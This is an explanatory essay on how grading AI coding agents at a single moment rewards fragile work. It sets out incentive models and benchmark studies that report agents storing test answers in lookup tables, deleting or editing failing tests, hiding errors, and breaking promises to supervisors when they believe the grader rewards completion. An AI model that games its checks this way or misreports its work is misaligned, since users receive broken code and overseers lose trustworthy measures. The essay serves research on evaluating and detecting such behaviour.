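# Work that passes at the deadline and fails afterwards: single-moment grading of AI agents

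## What a check at the deadline sees and what it misses

Single-moment grading means judging an AI agent's work only once, usually when the agent hands it over. Most benchmarks for AI systems that write software work this way, and developers use the same kind of grade to train those systems. It is quick and cheap, but code that looks finished at the deadline can fail a week or a year later without its grade changing.

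*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the term "AI agent" for an AI that can plan towards a goal, work through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent is usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from data to produce text. Developers give the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. They call the tools, and the code that connects them to the model, "scaffolding" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A coding agent writes, tests and debugs code, moves through a project's files and runs commands much as a human developer would, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

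### How a coding task gets its grade

A typical coding task starts with an existing program and a written report of a problem with it. The agent reads the files, changes some of them and hands over a patch, which is a record of those changes. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) compares a patch to the file changes a human developer submits for review. The grader then uses tests to check the patch. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer, and a test suite is a collection of tests.

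*SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark built from problem reports in real software projects. The grader adds the tests from the human developers' own repair to the project, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every test that failed on the broken program now passes and every test that passed before still passes. The second requirement guards against regression, a change that breaks something that worked. A missing test counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that half a repair, a repair that breaks something else and no valid patch at all therefore receive the same verdict.

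The same verdict can also be used to train agents, as the Qwen Team describes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team takes a finished change from a real project, separates the repair from its tests, and restores the project to its earlier, broken state. It keeps the tests only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. An agent in training then attempts the repair, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass.

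"Reward" has an exact meaning here. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a standard version. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a number between 0 and 1, the reward. An episode is a fixed run of such steps, and the agent picks the actions that it expects to bring the largest total reward before the episode ends. When tests supply the only reward, every step of a coding task except the last one, step m, pays nothing:

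r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ = rₘ, where rₘ is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any of them fails.

Whatever happens to the code after step m adds nothing to the sum. A short calculation of payoffs and probabilities shows how this can favour fragile work. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes the "episode" a developer has in mind, which might end when the reward arrives, from the period over which training actually pushes the agent to collect reward. These periods can differ, so a deadline in the instructions does not by itself determine how far ahead the agent aims.

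Tests on the finished files have merits, which Anthropic lists as speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility. Anthropic also draws a useful distinction between the transcript of an attempt and its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader who checks the database will not be misled by a false statement, but the check shows only the state of the database when the attempt ends. *The Verification Horizon* adds that, for code, the final files do not reveal how the agent arrived at them.

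A single-moment check is a grade that depends only on what can be observed of the work at one time. It can include any number of tests, such as a thousand run at noon on Friday.

### Three functions that pass the same tests

Suppose a shop needs a function that takes the day and month of an order and returns the delivery date. The year is always the current one. Delivery comes two days after the order, or on the following Monday if that day falls on a weekend. The test suite contains six order dates in 2026 with their correct delivery dates. For instance, an order on Wednesday 7 October must give Friday 9 October. The shop gives the task to three agents, all of which can read the tests.

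One agent writes the full rule. Its code takes the year from the computer's clock, works out the day of the week and moves weekend deliveries to Monday.

Another writes a lookup table. Its code contains the six tested dates and their six answers, and for any other date it returns nothing.

The remaining agent writes a rule that works for only one year. Its code treats 3 and 4 January as a weekend, which is right for 2026, and repeats that weekend every seven days. The answers are correct for every order placed in 2026. But the code ignores the year, and in 2027 each date falls one weekday later. A customer who orders on Thursday 7 January 2027 will be promised delivery on Saturday, when no van runs.

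All three functions pass all six tests, and all three agents get full marks.

The lookup table is a cosmetic completion, which is work that never met the request but looks as if it did when someone checks it. It relies on special-casing, which means writing code that recognises particular test inputs instead of solving the general problem. Its fault is a present defect, meaning one that already exists when the check is made but that the check misses. Anyone who tried Thursday 8 October on grading day would have found it.

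The grader in *SWE-bench* also misses less blatant defects that are already present at the deadline. It runs only the test files that the human repair changed, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). The study ran all the developers' tests on patches that had passed and compared the results with those of the human repair. Where the results differed, it repeated the test 20 times on the human repair to weed out tests that give erratic results. Some of the "solved" problems were not actually solved, and the reported success rates were notably too high. The grader could have found these faults at the deadline, because the tests that exposed them were already in the project.

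The one-year rule, by contrast, is a fragile completion, meaning work that meets the request when it is checked but fails under ordinary later use or change. Its failure in January is a later break, a failure that appears only because time passes or conditions change after the check. No order date that a tester could enter during 2026 would give a wrong answer. To find the failure, the tester would have to think of setting the computer's clock forward and then do it.

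Code can fail later even if nobody took a shortcut. If the carrier starts Saturday deliveries in March, the full rule will also give wrong dates, and nobody could fairly blame the agent. But a shortcut makes the next programmer's job harder. With the full rule, she changes one condition. With the one-year rule, she must first work out why the code singles out 3 and 4 January, and the lookup table has no rule for her to change. Deferred cost is the extra work, risk or repair that a shortcut leaves to whoever deals with the result next. It can arise even when every delivery date has been correct, for example if she has to make her change in November, while the one-year rule still works.

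*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about coding benchmarks in general, which it calls "snapshot" tests. An agent that hard-codes a brittle fix may pass the same tests as one that writes clean code, and the difference shows only when someone has to extend the code to meet new requirements. The paper cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. If that is roughly right, snapshot tests leave out the work that makes up most of the cost.

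### Why the agent wrote it that way

When a date comes out wrong in January, the shop learns that the code is bad, but not how it came to be bad. There are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The agent may have produced the shortcut because it scored well. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, which means scoring well on the measure used for reward without doing what the measure was meant to stand for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clear case. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that the agent could run while it worked and held-out tests that were kept back for grading. One task was to build a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. An agent instead produced a 2,900-line table that matched the test programs to stored outputs.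 The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent ranked candidates by visible score, so it kept the table. The model was not being trained during this experiment, so selection by score was enough to discard the better program. There is little doubt about the cause, because both programs survive in the record.

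The agent may also have been unable to do any better. In another *SpecBench* task, a database, agents often wrote separate pieces of code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results. Each piece worked alone, but they failed in combination because they did not share the information that a combined query needs. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues write that this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking". Yet they call the whole difference between visible and held-out scores the "reward hacking gap", and elsewhere take any positive gap as a sign of gaming. The measurement alone cannot show that a gap comes from gaming. In their experiments, weaker models had visible scores nearly as good as those of stronger models but larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill explained a good part of the difference.

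Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps distinguish these two causes. They added visible tests that combined several features, so that an agent could see that combinations mattered. On the database task the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9, so the agents evidently had the ability to handle combinations but hadn't known that they needed to. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved, which suggests that better tests do little for agents that lack the ability.

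The Qwen Team reports similarly ambiguous figures. In their training runs, 30% of attempts showed signs of fitting the code to the visible tests, and those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The agent fetched a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts, which passed 72.3% of the time. Of the two behaviors, only fetching was associated with higher reward on average. Agents may fit code to the tests when they are stuck. But these are correlations, and hard tasks could cause both the fitting and the low pass rate.

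The remaining possibility is that the request never said what the shop wanted. For an order placed on Wednesday 23 December 2026, the full rule promises delivery on Friday 25 December, because the request mentioned weekends but not public holidays. The agent did as it was told, so the full rule passes what engineers call verification ("did I build the system right?") but fails validation ("did I build the right system?"), as the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sums up the two terms. *The Verification Horizon* treats such gaps as normal, since people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Some of the task descriptions that the Qwen Team examined were only a few words long, and others relied on private discussions that the agent could not read.

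An omission in a task's instructions can also cause a competent agent to fail. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which found that the instructions might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in only one place.

To find out why the agent wrote a lookup table, the shop could change only the grading, by telling the agent that dates outside the six will also count. If the same agent then writes the full rule, the old grading was at fault. If it tries and fails, the shop needs a more capable agent. In either case, the Christmas delivery will still go wrong until somebody tells the agent about holidays.

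### Why AI safety has a use for deadlines

Deadlines also appear in AI safety as a protection, in proposals for agents that finish a bounded job, stop, and have no stake in the world afterwards. *Task goal*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can fully satisfy within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Another entry, *Task AGI*, contrasts a system that carries out such tasks on orders with a "Sovereign", which pursues its own long-term goals in the world, and argues that the limited system might be easier to make safe. Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical design in which the agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. All the agent's rewards are settled before its actions can affect anything outside, so it would gain nothing from power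 over the outside world. A time limit alone guarantees less. In *Task goal*, a broomstick is ordered to fill a cauldron before 1pm, but nothing in the order forbids it to wreck the world at 2pm. The limit only removes a motive to influence what happens later, and a shop that rewards its agent in January for dates that still hold would restore such a motive.

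## Why one check can make the fragile version pay better

Suppose the shop in the delivery example gives its agent 20 points if the date function passes Friday's tests and nothing if it fails. The agent's effort counts as a loss of 10 points for the full rule, which works in any year, and 4 points for the one-year rule. Both pass, so the agent ends up with 20 − 10 = 10 points if it writes the full rule and 20 − 4 = 16 if it writes the fragile one-year rule.

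The same reasoning applies to any single-moment check. Let s stand for everything the shop can observe at time T, R(s) for the reward, and c for the cost of the work:

payoff = R(s) − c

Two versions that produce the same s earn the same R(s), so the agent loses whatever extra it spends on durability, here 6 points. Raising the reward to 200 points leaves the same gap, with payoffs of 190 for the durable version and 196 for the fragile one. The wrong dates in January appear after T, so they don't affect either payoff.

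An AI agent does not get tired, but extra work can still have a "cost" because a developer may deduct points for computing time or the number of steps. Even if the reward depends only on passing, extra work can lower the agent's average reward by giving it more chances to make a mistake or run out of time. Suppose the agent gets the full rule working by the deadline in 60% of its attempts and the one-year rule in 90%. If a pass earns 20 points and there are no deductions, the durable version earns 12 points on average and the fragile one earns 18.

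*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward hacking that exploits a badly chosen reward from the kind that exploits bugs or loopholes in the agent's surroundings. The one-year rule is a badly chosen reward. The agent has broken no rule, so locking down the test files would not help, and the shop has to change what it pays for instead.

### When the durable version can still win

The calculation assumes that the reward depends only on what the shop observes on Friday, that both versions look the same that day, that the durable one takes more effort to write, that the agent can write either, and that it chooses between them based only on reward and effort. Delaying the check would remove the first assumption, but three of the others can fail even if the check stays on Friday.

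An agent may care whether its code lasts. If it values lasting code at v points, the durable version is worth 10 + v points to it, which is more than the fragile version's 16 when v is greater than 6. Many human programmers care about this, and an AI agent might too if its earlier training left it with a preference for tidy code.

The durable version may also take no extra work. Most programming languages come with a function that returns the weekday of any date. An agent that uses it can write the full rule in a few lines, and the one-year rule would take more work. If that work subtracts 4 points for the full rule and 5 for the one-year rule, the payoffs are 16 and 15.

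Or the check may test durability some of the time. Suppose the shop sometimes runs the tests with the computer's clock set to 2027, so that the one-year rule passes only with probability q, while the full rule always passes. The one-year rule then earns 20q − 4 on average. That is less than the full rule's 10 if q is below 0.7, so the shop needs to catch the one-year rule more than 30% of the time. Here a bigger reward does help, because the agent loses it if the rule is caught. With a reward of 200 points, the shop needs to catch the one-year rule only a little more than 3% of the time.

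Passing a check doesn't guarantee durability, even if the two usually go together. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in for the true reward "unhackable" if raising the expected score on the stand-in can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that if the agent could behave in any way, including at random, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it never varies with what the agent does. But a real agent will find only some of those behaviors, so a test with the clock moved forward can be well worth running even though some fragile program would pass it.

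### Paying for one part of a job

Economists have analyzed a more general version of this problem for human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and drill the basic skills they covered. Both sides could be right, because incentive pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention.

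Home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be miserable for the owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this with a model in which a contractor divides his attention between speed, which the owner can measure, and things like care over details, which she cannot. They assume that the job is worth nothing to her if he neglects the unmeasured part entirely. They also assume that he will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he will follow her wishes. Any bonus for speed would make him put all his attention into speed, leaving the job worthless to her, so the best contract in this model has no bonus.

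That is an extreme case, since every hour on one part of the job comes straight out of the other. More generally, two kinds of effort are substitutes if more of one makes the other costlier, and complements if more of one makes the other cheaper, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines the terms. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best rate of pay, α, for each unit of measured work. For a worker who is indifferent to risk and puts some effort into both parts, it comes down to

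α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured effort, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured effort. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. C₁₂ is how much the extra measured effort raises the cost of the next unit of unmeasured effort, and C₂₂ is how fast that cost rises as the worker does more unmeasured work. Suppose B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the fraction is one half. Each unit of measured effort then displaces unmeasured effort worth 4, so the employer should pay 10 − 4 = 6 for each measured unit. If the two kinds of effort are complements and the fraction is minus one half, she should pay 14, because rewarding measured effort also increases unmeasured effort.

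Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss a case much like durability, in which the employer cannot measure how an asset's value changes over time. A worker paid by the piece may neglect the machine he uses. If he owns the machine, he bears any loss in its value himself, so the employer can safely pay him more for output. A coding agent is like a worker who uses someone else's machine, because it hands over the code and keeps no stake in it.

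The economists' remedy of a flat wage does not carry over easily to training an AI. Their contractor will do some work even for a flat wage, but an agent that learns from reward learns nothing if every attempt gets the same reward.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI agents. In their version, an agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several kinds of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent follows the evaluation rather than the developer's real aims. If a kind of quality has true importance w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if its importance were

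λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between passing the tests and making the code last. Both matter equally (w = 1), the tests count only passing (r = 1), and each kind of quality grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. An agent with λ = 0 would spend five hours on each. With λ = 0.5, passing keeps its weight of 1 and durability drops to 0.5. The best split is then eight hours on passing and two on durability, so the agent neglects durability even though it still gives it some weight.

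Wang and Huang conclude that any agent optimised in this way will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out, and they call this structural rather than a bug that developers can fix. The proof is sound for their model, but the model gives each kind of quality a separate share of the effort. In the model, effort spent on passing the tests can never also make the code more durable, as it does when the agent uses the ready-made weekday function. The result is therefore a good guide to cases where durability takes extra work, but it doesn't show that durability always does.

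### A task that ends and a task that is cut off

In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, the same problem concerns what a time limit means. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that end at a fixed time, after which nothing matters, from tasks with no natural end that the developer periodically interrupts and restarts to give the agent more varied practice. They write that a common mistake is to treat the interruption as the end of the task.

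The difference shows up in how the agent learns the value of a state, meaning the total reward it can expect from that state onwards. After each step, the training procedure compares its current estimate with a target and moves the estimate towards it. With r for the reward just received, s′ for the state the agent has reached, and v(s′) for the estimated value of that state, the target is

r if the task has ended, and r + γ v(s′) if it goes on or was merely cut off.

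The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leaving out the second term at a time limit trains the agent as if no rewards could come after that point.

Pardo and colleagues use a small game to show the effect of a real time limit. The agent starts in a safe place, where it can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, and every step in the trap after that costs 1. If the game ends after T steps, the best strategy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the game ends before any penalties. If the time limit is only an interruption and γ is 0.99, the trap has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The target for the jump is then 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98, so the agent should never jump. The one-year rule is like this jump, with January as the first step in the trap.

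They found the same behaviour in a simulated robot called Hopper, which earns reward for moving forward. When the agent was given the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop normally until just before the limit, then throw itself forward and fall. This "photo finish", as they call it, gained a little extra distance but would have left the robot on the ground if the run had continued. They then trained agents to count the future reward expected from the final state whenever time ran out. One such agent, trained on episodes of at most 300 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

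A deadline can also make risks worth taking. In another of their games, a car must advance nine places to reach an exit. At each step it can stay in a queue, which moves it forward half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% chance of a crash. When the car has one place left to go, waiting is nearly certain to succeed if there is plenty of time, but overtaking is better if only one step remains, because it succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. The agent that knew the remaining time learned to adjust its driving to it, while agents that did not know it settled on various fixed habits.

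Adding the value of the final state to the shop's original sums would give the durable version 10 + V(durable) and the fragile one 16 + V(fragile), where V is the value of the code after Friday. The durable version has the higher total if its V is more than 6 points greater.

V is hard to estimate. Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, which usually come from exploring widely, and that an agent with little time and a fixed starting point may never reach some states. They suggest starting from many different ones. Hopper is an easy case because a robot in mid-hop at step 300 looks much like a robot in mid-hop at step 100, so the agent has already seen what tends to follow. A coding agent whose every episode ends at handover has never seen what happens afterwards, so its estimates for that period would be guesses that no experience had corrected.

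The estimate can fail in two other ways. First, Hopper would keep earning reward for distance if the run continued, but the shop's agent receives nothing after Friday, so an accurate estimate of its future reward is zero for both versions. Somebody has to decide what working dates in January are worth before there is anything to predict. Second, if the estimate relies on Friday's test results alone, V will be the same for both versions, and the fragile one will again be ahead by 6.

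### Shortcuts that nobody planned

Training can produce fragile work simply by reinforcing whatever scored well, even if the agent never works out when the check comes or what it will miss.

Suppose the agent that gets the full rule working in 60% of attempts and the one-year rule in 90% at first tries the one-year rule only one time in ten. The developer collects many attempts, discards those that fail, and trains the model to produce the two kinds in the proportions that remain. Of every 100 attempts, 54 full rules and 9 one-year rules pass, so the share of one-year rules rises from 10% to about 14%. Each round multiplies the odds of the one-year rule by 1.5. After ten rounds it makes up about 87% of attempts, though the agent never thought about January or the tests.

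If both versions passed equally often and took the same resources to produce, this procedure would favour neither. Selection needs some difference in score, though a small one is enough if training goes on long enough.

The diving robot learned to dive in much the same way. Pardo and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The robot's controller chooses each movement from its position, speed and remaining time, without first predicting where the robot will end up. Lunges made with little time left had scored well, so they became more common.

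*Reward is not the optimization target* argues more broadly that a very capable agent trained with methods like PPO need not end up pursuing reward, though many people expect it to. Reward shapes what an agent does without necessarily becoming its goal. Wang and Huang's model is compatible with this view because it requires only that the agent choose as if it were maximising something, whatever goes on inside it.

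### Telling a habit from a plan

Some agents may nevertheless plan around the check. Such an agent would predict what the grader will look at and then choose the easiest work that would pass. On Friday its code could be identical to that of an agent that writes one-year rules out of habit. If the check changed, the planner would adapt at once, but the other agent would keep writing one-year rules until further training removed the habit.

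Reading the agent's written reasoning may not be enough to tell them apart. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that one model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight as training went on, but they could not read the reason for its bad actions directly from that text.

Telling the agent about a new check does not settle its motive either. If the shop announces that it will run the tests again in January and the agent then writes the full rule, the agent may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the shop wants code that lasts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, solved this problem by setting the grader's wishes against those of other people. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents,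 such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Teaching the beliefs through documents also made the model less likely to recognise the set-up as a test.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A fixed habit can't explain the late version's results, because its honesty evidently depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

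They also examined two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the test files. If a model had learned only that habit, the grader's supposed preference between two equivalent coding styles should not affect its code. On short programming tasks, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the supposedly preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5 the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, which is closer to what the habit alone would produce, although the invented documents were about OpenAI and may have influenced another company's model less.

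This is good evidence that some models act on beliefs about their grader, but weaker evidence about deadlines. The upward trend comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and none of the planted beliefs was about how long code should last or when anyone would check it.

The shop could adapt the method to find out. It would tell one copy of its agent that the grader tests only this year's dates but the shop wants code that lasts. It would tell another copy that the grader will test again in January but the shop wants a throwaway script. An agent that plans around the check would write the one-year rule in the first case and the full rule in the second. An agent that serves the shop would do the opposite. An agent that writes the one-year rule both times either does so out of habit or cannot write the full rule, and announcing a January check would not improve its next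 piece of work.

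## How coding agents pass tests without finishing the job

Agents can write code that passes its tests in many ways without doing what the user asked. Some are obvious to anyone who reads the code, while others look like ordinary programming until someone relies on the result. The shop's date function can illustrate most of them.

### From stored answers to parts that don't fit together

The crudest shortcut is to store the answers, as the shop's lookup table does. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, an agent built a larger table that passed for a compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs. Its "compiler" calculated a fingerprint of each program it received, looked it up in the table, and printed the saved output. The table was useless on the held-out tests because it didn't contain the fingerprints of those programs.

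An agent that can edit the tests may weaken them instead of fixing faulty code. If a test expects Monday and the function returns Saturday, the agent can change the expected day or remove the test. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists deleting failing tests instead of fixing them as one of the model's "overeager" behaviours.

Agents can also hide errors without changing the tests. Suppose the date function crashes whenever the order form sends the month as a word. The agent adds a line that catches the crash and returns an empty date, instead of converting the word to a number. A test that checks only whether the order goes through will pass, but the customer's confirmation will have no delivery date. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a written policy that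 bans a similar shortcut, removing a feature because it causes errors.

Other repairs are real but fix only what the test checks. For example, a customer complains that the shop promised her a Saturday delivery, and the test for the repair checks the date on the order page. The agent corrects the date on that page but doesn't fix the faulty function that calculates delivery dates. The warehouse's packing list still shows Saturday because it uses the same function.

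The subtlest fault may involve no shortcut, only a mistake that a careful human programmer could easily make. Suppose the agent adds a holiday rule that runs after the weekend rule and moves any delivery due on a holiday to the next day. Each rule works when tested alone. But the weekend rule leaves a delivery due on Friday 25 December 2026 unchanged, and the holiday rule then moves it to Saturday.

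All these faults are present defects, so they are far easier to count than later breaks, such as the one-year rule's failure in January. The benchmarks below all test the code as the agent handed it over, so they count only present defects.

### One feature at a time, then several together

*SpecBench*, the source of the compiler table, focuses on features that work individually but fail in combination. Each of its 30 tasks asks for a whole program. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the benchmark's reference solution, and the largest is the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, unfinished starter code and an average of 59 visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests, which average 93 per task, combine the same features as a user would. On the database task, for instance,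 one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test joins two tables, groups the result and then filters the groups.

The specification warns the agent that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both the visible and the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect a sound program to score equally well on both.

The experiments covered three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which was paired with several models. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests were lower and varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three methods for choosing which drafts to develop further. Longer searches did not reliably close the agents' gaps.

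Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which nine runs in ten did not exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the model solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the number of ways parts can interact grows much faster than the number of parts, so tests of single features cover a shrinking share of the interactions.

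The trend is loose, however, with length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). All the programs of 25,000 lines or more are in C or Go, while most of those under 10,000 are in Python, so part of the growth in the gap could come from the language or the kind of program. The figures suggest that visible tests can badly overstate how well large programs work, but they are too scattered to predict the gap for any particular program.

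### Does the gap measure hacking or inability?

Zhao and colleagues argue that every gap is gaming because the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification. But when they read a selection of the programs, they found that deliberate exploits such as the compiler table were rare. Far more often, the parts failed to work together or the program mishandled unusual inputs.

The database program that failed most of its held-out tests shows how this happens. One held-out query joins a table of employees to a table of departments and groups the result by a column from the join. The grouping code looked only at the original table, so it could not find the column.

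A further experiment gives the best reason to doubt that gaming explains every gap. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line compiler that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had checked it against GCC's own collection of more than 900 test programs and had never tuned it to the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The model could not have gamed the visible tests, because they played no part in its work.

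Nearly all the failures came from held-out tests that check whether the compiler reports an error when given an invalid program, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. GCC's collection contains only valid programs, so nothing had pushed the model to handle invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, with GCC's collection as the target, but it could equally be an ordinary omission. Either way, a gap of about 15 points on this task can arise without any fitting to the visible tests. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was 55 points, and the lookup table's was 97.

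A small gap can mislead too. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero, so the gap is useful only alongside the held-out score. Some test sets are also small. The database task has 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. The drop from 35 points to 9 when agents could see tests of combined features therefore amounts to roughly three tests.

The hacking label is also doubtful in an earlier experiment, described in the paper's appendix. Agents tried to speed up 43 routines that run on graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, a routine ran faster by itself but gave no improvement when the researchers used it to train a full model. They counted all these cases as hacking. But if a routine takes up little of the total running time, an agent can honestly make it much faster without visibly changing the total.

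What the gap does measure well is how far a developer would go wrong by trusting the visible tests.

### Watching for the method as well as the score

In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that first appeared in November 2025, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) try to identify the shortcut itself. They took 154 hard problems from programming contests and put each in a folder with a blank solution file, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent has ten minutes and can read and change everything in the folder. The researchers keep back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and don't tell the agent about them.

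They then looked for cheating in three ways. They ran the held-out tests, checked whether the agent had altered the test files, and asked other language models to judge the final code. If any of these checks flagged a solution, a person reviewed it. They tried Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results below cover the 145 problems whose tests were sound.

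| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial rule | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Blatant cases were few. Codex stored an answer in one case, Claude Code did so in three, and Gemini CLI altered one test file, though its solution was correct anyway. The partial rules, which Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, are harder to classify. One kind computes the answer properly for small inputs and returns 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. The researchers count this as undesirable rather than as reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort. Partial rules seldom succeeded, and 24 of Claude Code's 30 failed even the visible tests.

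Held-out tests flagged some honest attempts and missed some partial rules. Across all three agents and all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, three were partial rules, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's other partial rules passed every visible and held-out test because the contest's test cases happened not to cover the inputs on which they failed. Checking for changed test files mostly flagged cleanup by Gemini CLI, which deleted the test script only after it had found a correct solution.

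The language models that read the code did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the sound problems, over an honest solution with an adjustable number in it, and missed no known shortcuts. But people mainly reviewed solutions that some detector had flagged, so the researchers would usually have missed any shortcut that every detector missed. There were also only 12 confirmed cases, all in short programs, and Gabor and colleagues note that others have had less success with language-model judges on larger programs.

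### When no honest answer will pass

The remaining nine problems in *EvilGenie* had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several correct answers, and others contained wrong data. Codex stored answers on four of these problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for exact rates, but the difference from the problems with sound tests is large.

Gomez gave 14 newer models five attempts at each of the nine faulty problems. The share of attempts that involved hacking ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus to 55.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It was 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.1% for Claude Fable 5. The rates were close to zero on sound problems. These figures count any change to the test files as hacking, even if the agent's solution was correct, so they aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

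Hacking rates varied as much between problems as between models. Among the eight models that Gomez studied further, hacking ranged from 2.5% of attempts on one problem to 77.5% on another. The tests for the second problem accept only one arbitrary choice among many correct answers, so an honest program has almost no chance of passing. When Gomez gave those eight models both a policy against shortcuts and a way to report a broken test, hacking fell from 23.6% of attempts to 5.3%, and they solved about as many problems as before. Evidently, the agents could avoid many of the shortcuts once they had another way to deal with a test they could not pass.

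Anthropic has used impossible coding problems for a similar purpose. According to *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them when its instructions did not mention hacking and 20.0% when they told it not to hack. Both rates were lower than those of all earlier models.

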